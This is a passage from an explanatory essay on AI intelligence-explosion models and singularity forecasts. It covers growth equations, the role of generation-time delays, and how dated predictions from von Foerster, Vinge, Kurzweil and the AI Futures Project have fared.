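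dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures its productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, which is only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β. Thorstad's analogy of an overfished pond describes the case where β is well above zero.

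If the workforce stays fixed and β is positive, growth cannot even remain exponential. But if AI does the research, the workforce grows with A. Let A measure how efficiently AI systems run, so that a stock of computing power C can support a workforce of L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is singular if λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

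This model increases the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also put research effort into becoming more intelligent.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the model, taken from the working paper behind GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). These values give r = 1.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 19 months in total.

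I would not put much weight on that number.

A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the work done, the opposite of what duplicated effort would cause. Jones's model, as Ord presents it, caps λ at 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. The working paper also cites an estimate of the ratio λ/β, with a 90% credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094. Singular growth requires a ratio above 1, so the interval is consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

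### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with r, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A. He lets the speed of progress be any positive function of capability, f(A). A small gain dA then takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to go from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). Growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral equals 1, the date of the asymptote in the worked example.

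Now let f(A) = A log A, using the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Starting from 2, A is about 7 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and 27 quadrillion at t = 4.

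Something like this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. But Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back. Ord accepts that growth of this intermediate kind is a narrow possibility in equations like these, where improvement is continuous.

### Improvement in rounds

But AI systems improve in steps, because each system has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work. The time this takes is called the generation time.

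Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A, which is the step-by-step version of the r = 2 example. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. A grows very quickly but never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. Making each round add more doesn't change this.

A shrinking doubling time doesn't by itself produce an asymptote either. In the fourth year of this example, A grows 43-fold, so its doubling time has fallen from a year to about ten weeks. A still stays finite at every date because each generation takes a year.

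To get one, the rounds themselves have to shrink, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- Capability would pass every finite level if the rounds continued forever.

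Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to 2, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their sum eventually passes any number. The condition on capability is much easier to meet. Adding 1 in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on.

Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. If the nth round takes 1/n years, growth is not singular even when that round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, growth is singular even when that round adds only 1/n to A.

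If A starts at 1, the non-singular process takes a little over two years to reach a number with 620 digits. The singular process adds only about 14 to A in its first million rounds, which take more than thirteen years. It goes to infinity after about a century, but grows slowly for most of that time. Knowing whether growth is singular is therefore little help in predicting how much will change in the next decade.

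### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum delay

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined buying computers to serve as artificial computer scientists. The more of them there are, the faster the cost of computing falls, so the same money buys even more of them. He assumed that human computer scientists on their own halve the cost of computing every four years.

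In Solomonoff's equations, the research community becomes infinitely large after 4.62 years if yearly spending is enough to buy machines, at the starting price, that match the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He concluded from the 11.11-year case only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

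Ord retells the idea in a simpler form. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the computers are infinitely fast.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because making new chips takes at least that long. The first four rounds take two years, one year, six months and three months. After 3.75 years, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. Every later round also takes three months, so after four years, when their speed would have become infinite without this limit, they are only 32 times as fast.

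From then on, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. With this three-month minimum, growth is exponential and speed never becomes infinite, but the growth is still extremely fast. If nothing else got in the way, computers would be about 540 million times as fast by the end of the tenth year as at the start, compared with 32 times as fast at the original pace of one doubling every two years.

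Once the rounds of improvement stop getting shorter, growth depends on how much each round achieves. If each one adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If later rounds multiply capability by ever larger factors, growth remains faster than exponential. Li and colleagues analyse a case of this second kind by adding a delay between finding an improvement and putting it to work. Any fixed delay removes the singularity in their model. With a three-month delay and their values of λ and β, the total number of doublings completed eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

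Ord thinks a constant percentage gain per round is quite plausible. In that case, an explosion would go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as capability approaches a ceiling, which might be well below the most intelligent system that physics allows. For example, training data could run short, or neural networks might prove a limited way to build minds.

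### Three loops with different delays

The generation time also depends on what AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

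The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough and which leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The last column shows how far each loop could raise effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | A trillionfold |
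| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a new stock of chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Below 1, progress slows down. Chip production can accelerate more easily, since twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that growth. With all three loops running together, the chance of acceleration rises to about 90%. An explosion could therefore still follow if the software loop died out, but it would start slowly because factories take time to build.

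Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI might keep shortening these delays, because better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient. Ord agrees that the delays could fall a long way, but he expects each to reach a minimum. Some loops already take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software tools around it, but the agent will probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model doesn't change.

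Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that the minimum is low enough for effective computing power to eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as the recent pace. Part of their evidence is that fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. Even if they are right, a delay of a day rules out singular growth just as a delay of a year does.

Feedback loops can also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. If Ord is right about generation times, something would interrupt the process before the singularity. The simulation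 is better evidence that modest automation in other fields could matter a great deal than of when anything would become infinite.

### How early an observer could tell

Li and colleagues ask how soon after an intelligence explosion began an observer could distinguish it from steady exponential growth. In their model, ideas arrive at random times and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average rate of arrival stays constant if growth is steady, but if growth is explosive, each idea makes the next one arrive sooner on average.

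The assumptions favor the observer, who sees each idea the moment it arrives and knows both the initial rate and exactly how much faster ideas would come in an explosion. After a set number of ideas, the observer must decide which kind of growth it is, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever kind it is.

The time left before the singularity depends heavily on how much each idea improves capability. If each improves it by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take about 6.6 months to arrive and leave an average of ten months. If each doubles capability, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months and leave only 1.7 months. If each multiplies capability by ten, the observer has about eight days left. Smaller ideas leave more time because they provide many more data points early on.

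Large ideas also make the date harder to predict. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the singularity arrives between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start in 90% of cases. If each idea doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. With ideas that large, a response that takes a year to prepare has at least a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it begins while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The doubling time in the example is 4.5 months at the start, so even a response begun on the first day would fall short of 95%.

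Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The countdown also assumes that ideas improve research as soon as they arrive, and their result on delays shows that the singularity disappears without that assumption. In the real world, a few big breakthroughs would probably still give less warning than many small ones.

Real observers are worse off in some ways, because they see papers and product releases instead of ideas, and they don't know the initial rate. But they can observe things the model leaves out, such as who is doing the research. GovAI notes that in August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

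Past measurements can't show that growth is singular, because they cover a finite stretch, while the blow-up condition and the Zeno condition both depend on what happens all the way to infinity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, there would be no asymptote, though many people would assume there was one. Similarly, the shrinking doubling time in TasteVal is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration leads to an asymptote.

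### What could become infinite

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite in a finite time. They use singular equations because these might closely fit a long stretch of real growth before failing, just as an exponential can describe the early spread of a disease that later runs out of people to infect.

Some measures of capability could become infinite without anything strange happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time a machine runs between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some type of task, this time would be infinite, while the percentage of tasks it got right would reach 100. The research organization METR publishes a well-known measure of AI progress called "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Ord thinks this measure is somewhat similar. It could go to infinity while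 the system still lacked creativity or learned much more slowly than a person.

But switching to a different scale doesn't always remove an infinity. If a measure goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, so a forecaster can use either one for singular growth. The choice does matter for claims that growth is faster than exponential, because the logarithm of a quantity can grow much more slowly than the quantity itself.

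Kurzweil, one of the people most associated with the singularity, doubted that a mathematical singularity would occur. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, quoted by Ord, he preferred the A log A equation because it has no asymptote. He found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Very large changes can happen without an asymptote, or even faster-than-exponential growth. Ord imagines AI making research ten times as fast, with no further speed-up after that. The curve of progress would keep its shape but be compressed in time, so ten years of advances would arrive every year. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to deal with each advance.

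## Dated predictions of the singularity and how they have fared

The equations for runaway growth give a date only when someone puts numbers into them. People were predicting dates for something like the singularity before there were electronic computers. Such a prediction is an ordinary forecast if it names a date and describes something an observer can check when that date arrives. One of the oldest predictions named a date but described little that an observer could check.

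### Henry Adams and coal

The American historian Henry Adams noticed that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he used it as a measure of progress in general. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 and later extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

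A quantity that doubles every ten years never becomes infinite, so Adams also assumed that history passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If a mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase after it should last about 17 years and the next about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, thought would reach its limit around 2025.

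This method can't be right, because the answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. If Adams had counted in months, the electrical phase would have lasted five years and ended in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

Coal output rose roughly tenfold from 1900 to 2020, whereas doubling every ten years would have multiplied it about 4,000 times. Adams gave no way of measuring thought, so nobody in 2025 could have said whether it had reached its limit.

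### World population and Friday, November 13, 2026

Half a century later, three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois made a much better attempt. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used a quantity that people actually count, and gave a formula and a margin of error.

They observed that crowding usually slows a population's growth because animals compete for food. They suggested that humans are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, and a bigger coalition may be better at fending off hazards and improving living conditions. The growth rate per person should then rise with the population. If it rises in proportion, total growth is proportional to the square of the population. This is the r = 2 case of the self-improvement equation, and its solution has a vertical asymptote.

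To test this, they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the asymptote. The asymptote came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and 2026.87 is Friday, November 13, 2026. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve.

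The population estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the 2026 date with the same formula and the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

On November 13, 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The formula gives about 60 trillion for the day before.

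The curve went wrong long before that. Its yearly growth rate is 0.99/τ, which should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994. Yet in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still above the curve, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It had been above the curve in 1960 and took decades to lose its lead. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the model was doing well about a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall. For 2020 the formula gave a population of 27 billion, but the actual figure was 7.8 billion.

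Growth left the curve because birth rates fell. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and now has a little over two. Before then, more people produced more inventions, and those inventions supported still more people. Technology kept improving after 1960, but the gains no longer led to larger families. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats 1960 as the year the singularity "was cancelled", and suggests that AI could restart the loop by letting money buy more researchers. The loop would then no longer depend on birth rates, though its other steps could still fail.

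*Doomsday* forecast an infinite population only on the condition, stated in its subtitle, that "it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. Growth did not continue that way, and the three researchers had not wanted it to. They called for a way to hold the population constant, which they said meant roughly halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just above two children. The birth rate and family size have since fallen close to those levels, though without the kind of central control mechanism they imagined.

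Two weeks later, a magazine left out the "if" in its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (Science News, 1960). The researchers had invited this by calling the date "doomsday" and writing that the clever population would annihilate itself. They were also partly joking. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and *Ingenious* (2020), a profile of his laboratory, describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek and von Foerster as a performer who had done magic tricks in his youth.

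Even if birth rates had stayed high, the population could not have become infinite. The researchers found that extending the curve backwards gives a similarly absurd result, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They explained that the formula assumes people who communicate, an assumption that loses its meaning in the distant past. The curve fit two thousand years of population history well, but that did not guarantee it would hold outside that period. Li and colleagues opened their paper on intelligence explosions with this example a month before the predicted date. They note that hyperbolic growth has now returned as a hypothesis about software.

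### Good's century and Vinge's range

In 1965 Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and clearly nobody built one in that time. But this was a modest miss, because "more probable than not" could mean 51%, and nearly half of all predictions made with that confidence should be expected to fail.

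Vinge was more careful about dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The less cautious thirty-year forecast in his abstract ran out in 2023, and nobody had built such an intelligence by then, unless we count machines that beat people at some tasks and not others. His range of dates has not yet ended.

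People would find it hard to agree on whether the singularity had happened. One of Vinge's four routes to it was a human working so closely with a computer that the pair counted as superhumanly intelligent. In the same paper, he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. On a generous reading, the singularity could therefore have already happened by 1993. Someone applying a stricter standard in 2026 could accept that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and still say the singularity hasn't happened, because AI still seems worse than people at choosing what to research.

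Vinge based the range largely on computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. Small changes in such estimates move the date a long way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario, records in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 in 1988, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999. The group nevertheless thinks estimates based on computing power have a surprisingly good record, mainly because Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used them around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, which looks much more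 reasonable now than it did then.

Vinge offered a way to test his prediction. If no singularity was coming, he expected improvements in hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware kept improving, which supports his assumption about hardware but is little evidence that superhuman minds would follow.

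The positive signs he listed are much weaker evidence. He expected automation to reach higher-level jobs and radical ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, his ideas might take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he thought this took about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Both signs could also appear if progress sped up for a while but superhuman intelligence never arrived.

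### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil relied on hardware too, but he knew that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. A typical technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as engineers run into its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. According to his law of accelerating returns, a new technology takes over before the old one is exhausted, and its curve is steeper because people build it with the help of the old one. Computing as a whole kept getting cheaper as it moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, even though each of these had limits.

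As Fisher and Severini describe it, Kurzweil then extends the pattern from the first chemical structures, shortly after the Big Bang, through life, brains and human technology to the singularity in the mid-2040s. Afterwards, he expects intelligence to spread out from Earth and reorganize the matter of the universe for computation. He has called the singularity our "destiny". Using the law this way is different from predicting chip prices, because the milestones come from very different processes and somebody has to choose which ones go on the graph.

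Kurzweil's two main dates are easier to judge than the law, and he has a bet on one of them, 2029. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and they agreed on detailed rules. Human judges interview the machine and several people at length by text, and the machine has to fool most of the judges. Kurzweil could win even if no machine equals people at everything, because the test covers only conversation.

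Kurzweil also predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of the book. He based this figure on computing power, which could reach the predicted level while people still ran their own affairs in a world they understood. Reaching it would therefore not settle whether the singularity, as Vinge meant it, had occurred. The singularity could also occur before computing power reached that level, if better software produced superintelligence on far less hardware.

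Scores for Kurzweil's earlier predictions depend heavily on who grades them. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009, and counted 86% as correct. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they found fewer than half to be true or even weakly true. A later group of volunteers marked most of his predictions for 2019 as false. His score differs from the volunteers' partly because some predictions are worded vaguely. Someone grading a prediction that a device will be common, for example, has to decide how many people must own one.

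Even if the predictions for 2009 had largely come true, they would have been weak evidence about 2045. Most concerned consumer electronics and other technology already under development, and none required a machine to improve itself.

The forecaster Theodore Modis objects that the chain of S-curves should itself be one large S-curve. Each new technology may take over from the last, but the whole process depends on a finite world and will eventually level off too. He may well be right about the shape, but we can't tell from the shape alone when the levelling off will begin.

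With ordinary noise in the data, early growth on an S-curve looks exponential and gives almost no information about where it will level off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is g(1 − N/M), where g is the starting rate, N is the present level and M is the ceiling. Growth is still at 99% of its starting rate when N is 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when N is 10% of it. Modis himself set a ceiling too low when he forecast that internet use would level off at about 72%.

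So neither side can settle the matter by drawing a curve through past data. Kurzweil needs a new technology to be ready whenever an old one reaches its limits, and Modis needs a way to estimate the ceiling before growth visibly slows. The AI Futures Project discusses a newer method with the same problem, which is to extrapolate the revenue of leading AI companies. In late 2025 that revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this projection some weight but admits that there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

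### Past it, in it, and on the eve of it

Sam Altman has made three statements about how close humanity is to the singularity. In June 2025 he said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," as quoted by Klainerman. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity," in a podcast released in July 2026. In another podcast, released on December 6, 2026, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity," according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

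The first and third statements are compatible if we take the black hole literally, because someone falling in would cross the horizon before reaching the centre. The July statement doesn't fit, because nobody can be in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December unless the word changed its meaning in between.

ABC News explained Altman's July remark as a claim that AI had become able to improve itself, which describes recursive self-improvement and has been true in some respects for years. Sanders explained the December remark as referring to a point where AI advances so fast that humans can no longer control or understand it. Altman did not offer a test for either, and Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold and no set date. In the December podcast Altman also predicted an end to the common cold and mentioned space elevators and nanobots that AI might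 build. Anyone could check whether these happen, but he gave no deadline for them and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

Vinge had expected something like this. In his slides *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end might be debated. In such a transition, a sincere and well-informed person could say that it had begun and later decide that it hadn't. The statement would then report only an impression at the time, and could not be judged right or wrong.

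Researchers haven't agreed on better terms either. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) charts the terms writers have used for such changes since Good and finds that most were coined once and never used again. "Singularity" and "intelligence explosion" are among the few that caught on, but researchers still have no shared test for either.

### What researchers say when asked for a date

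Surveys avoid this problem by defining a milestone and asking many people when it will arrive. The answers depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 if it meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 if it meant machines that could fully automate every occupation.

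An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through together. Answers also varied widely depending on whether respondents had to give the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability.

We could still score such a forecast. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people well before 2047, the typical respondent's forecast was too late. But the survey recorded what researchers believed in 2023, before most of the progress in mathematics and AI research shown by the TasteVal and theorem-proving results, so its medians are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

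### The AI Futures Project and 2027

The forecasts with the most detailed criteria come from the AI Futures Project. Its original scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), followed AI progress from mid-2025 to superintelligence. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Many readers still took 2027 as the date the group expected.

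In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. One of the largest shortfalls was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

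The overall figure involves some judgment. Averaging by category gives about 58–66%, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. One published graph also contained an error, so progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete looks either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, depending on which curve we use. Still, few forecasters make so many numerical predictions or publish the results when they fall short.

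The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. In December 2025 a new model moved its median for a "superhuman coder" from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. These revisions came with published reasons and did not always postpone the event, though some critics treat repeatedly moved dates as a sign of religious belief.

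The biggest change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

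Their main evidence was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%. The model apparently underestimated the speed of AI progress, after the earlier 2025 scenario had overestimated it.

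They then extended the new trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of research taste gives the second half of 2027. Projecting the share of Anthropic's research work that AI has automated gives late 2027, and projecting staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027.

This agreement is less reassuring because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either could shift more than one of them together. If the speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, there is much less reason for the revision.

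Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Two weeks later, METR researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that even public models are becoming harder to assess.

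The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is also hard to apply, because no company will have to choose between using only AI and using only humans. Somebody will have to judge what a company would have chosen. The forecast succeeds if informed people agree by the end of 2027 that a leading company would pick the AI, and fails if the best human researchers are still clearly worth more at that point. If the companies keep the evidence to themselves, outsiders may have to take their word for it.

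The second milestone is easier for outsiders to test. If leading AI still reliably loses to top experts in several important fields at the start of 2028, it hasn't reached the milestone. But a forecast of 35–65% is compatible with either outcome. To judge the group's probabilities, we would have to score many of its forecasts, as Lifland and Kokotajlo have begun to do.

The prediction also assumes no slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development, because they think companies are not on track to make such a researcher safe. If the industry does so and 2027 passes without such a researcher, the missed date will not show that they were wrong about what would have happened without the slowdown.

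## Whether the future beyond a singularity can be predicted at all

Vinge thought people before the singularity could not foresee what comes after it. This claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that nobody can foresee the details, such as what a superintelligence will invent, which still leaves plenty of room for planning. The strong version is that nobody can foresee anything that matters, including whether any humans will still be alive. If the strong version is true, planning for the world after the singularity is pointless, because nobody has any reason to think one action will turn out better than another.

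### The wall in science fiction

Vinge ran into the problem as a writer. The important sequel to his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell turned it down, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment.

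By 1993 Vinge believed that other writers had run into the same difficulty. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their strangest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning one solar system seemed to belong to a time after humans.

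This mainly supports the weak form. A novelist needs particulars, such as what a character says and why. Someone who can't write convincing dialogue for a superintelligence may still be able to say whether it could travel faster than light, or whether people should be afraid of it.

### A different kind of mind

Vinge's better reason for thinking the future would be unpredictable is strong superhumanity, the possibility that a superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind as well as speed. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insight just by running faster, though he added that the result might be different if the mind were cleverly rewired first. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considers only greater speed.

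Vinge expected the rewiring to change what a self is. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem, would have no fixed boundaries between them. He thought the resulting world would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which is based on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels such as speech. If he is right, we could describe that world accurately and still not know whether to hope for it.

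The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. He noticed that they most often criticized the claim that the future beyond a singularity is unknowable, whereas people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine.

Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly, and humans can. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this and held the strong form by intuition. He had also come to find a less extreme possibility more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a human's, while its unconscious parts coordinate vast amounts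 of information. Such a creature would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

Vinge still defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past progress and harder to understand. Hanson found this hard to object to and concluded that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable".

Hanson's argument doesn't establish that people could predict what a superintelligence would do, because it is much easier to understand an idea once somebody explains it than to predict it. Many mathematicians can follow a proof they could never have found. Similarly, humans might understand a superintelligence's discoveries afterwards without having been able to predict them.

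### Unsure of every move, sure of the winner

People usually support the strong form of the claim that the future beyond a singularity is unpredictable with an argument from chess. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue, so weaker players can't predict all its moves. By the same reasoning, nobody less intelligent than a superintelligence can predict everything it will do.

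This is correct, but it only concerns the moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win and could be almost certain it would beat an ordinary player. As a player gets better, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty", although it is a reason to reject the strong form of Vinge's claim.

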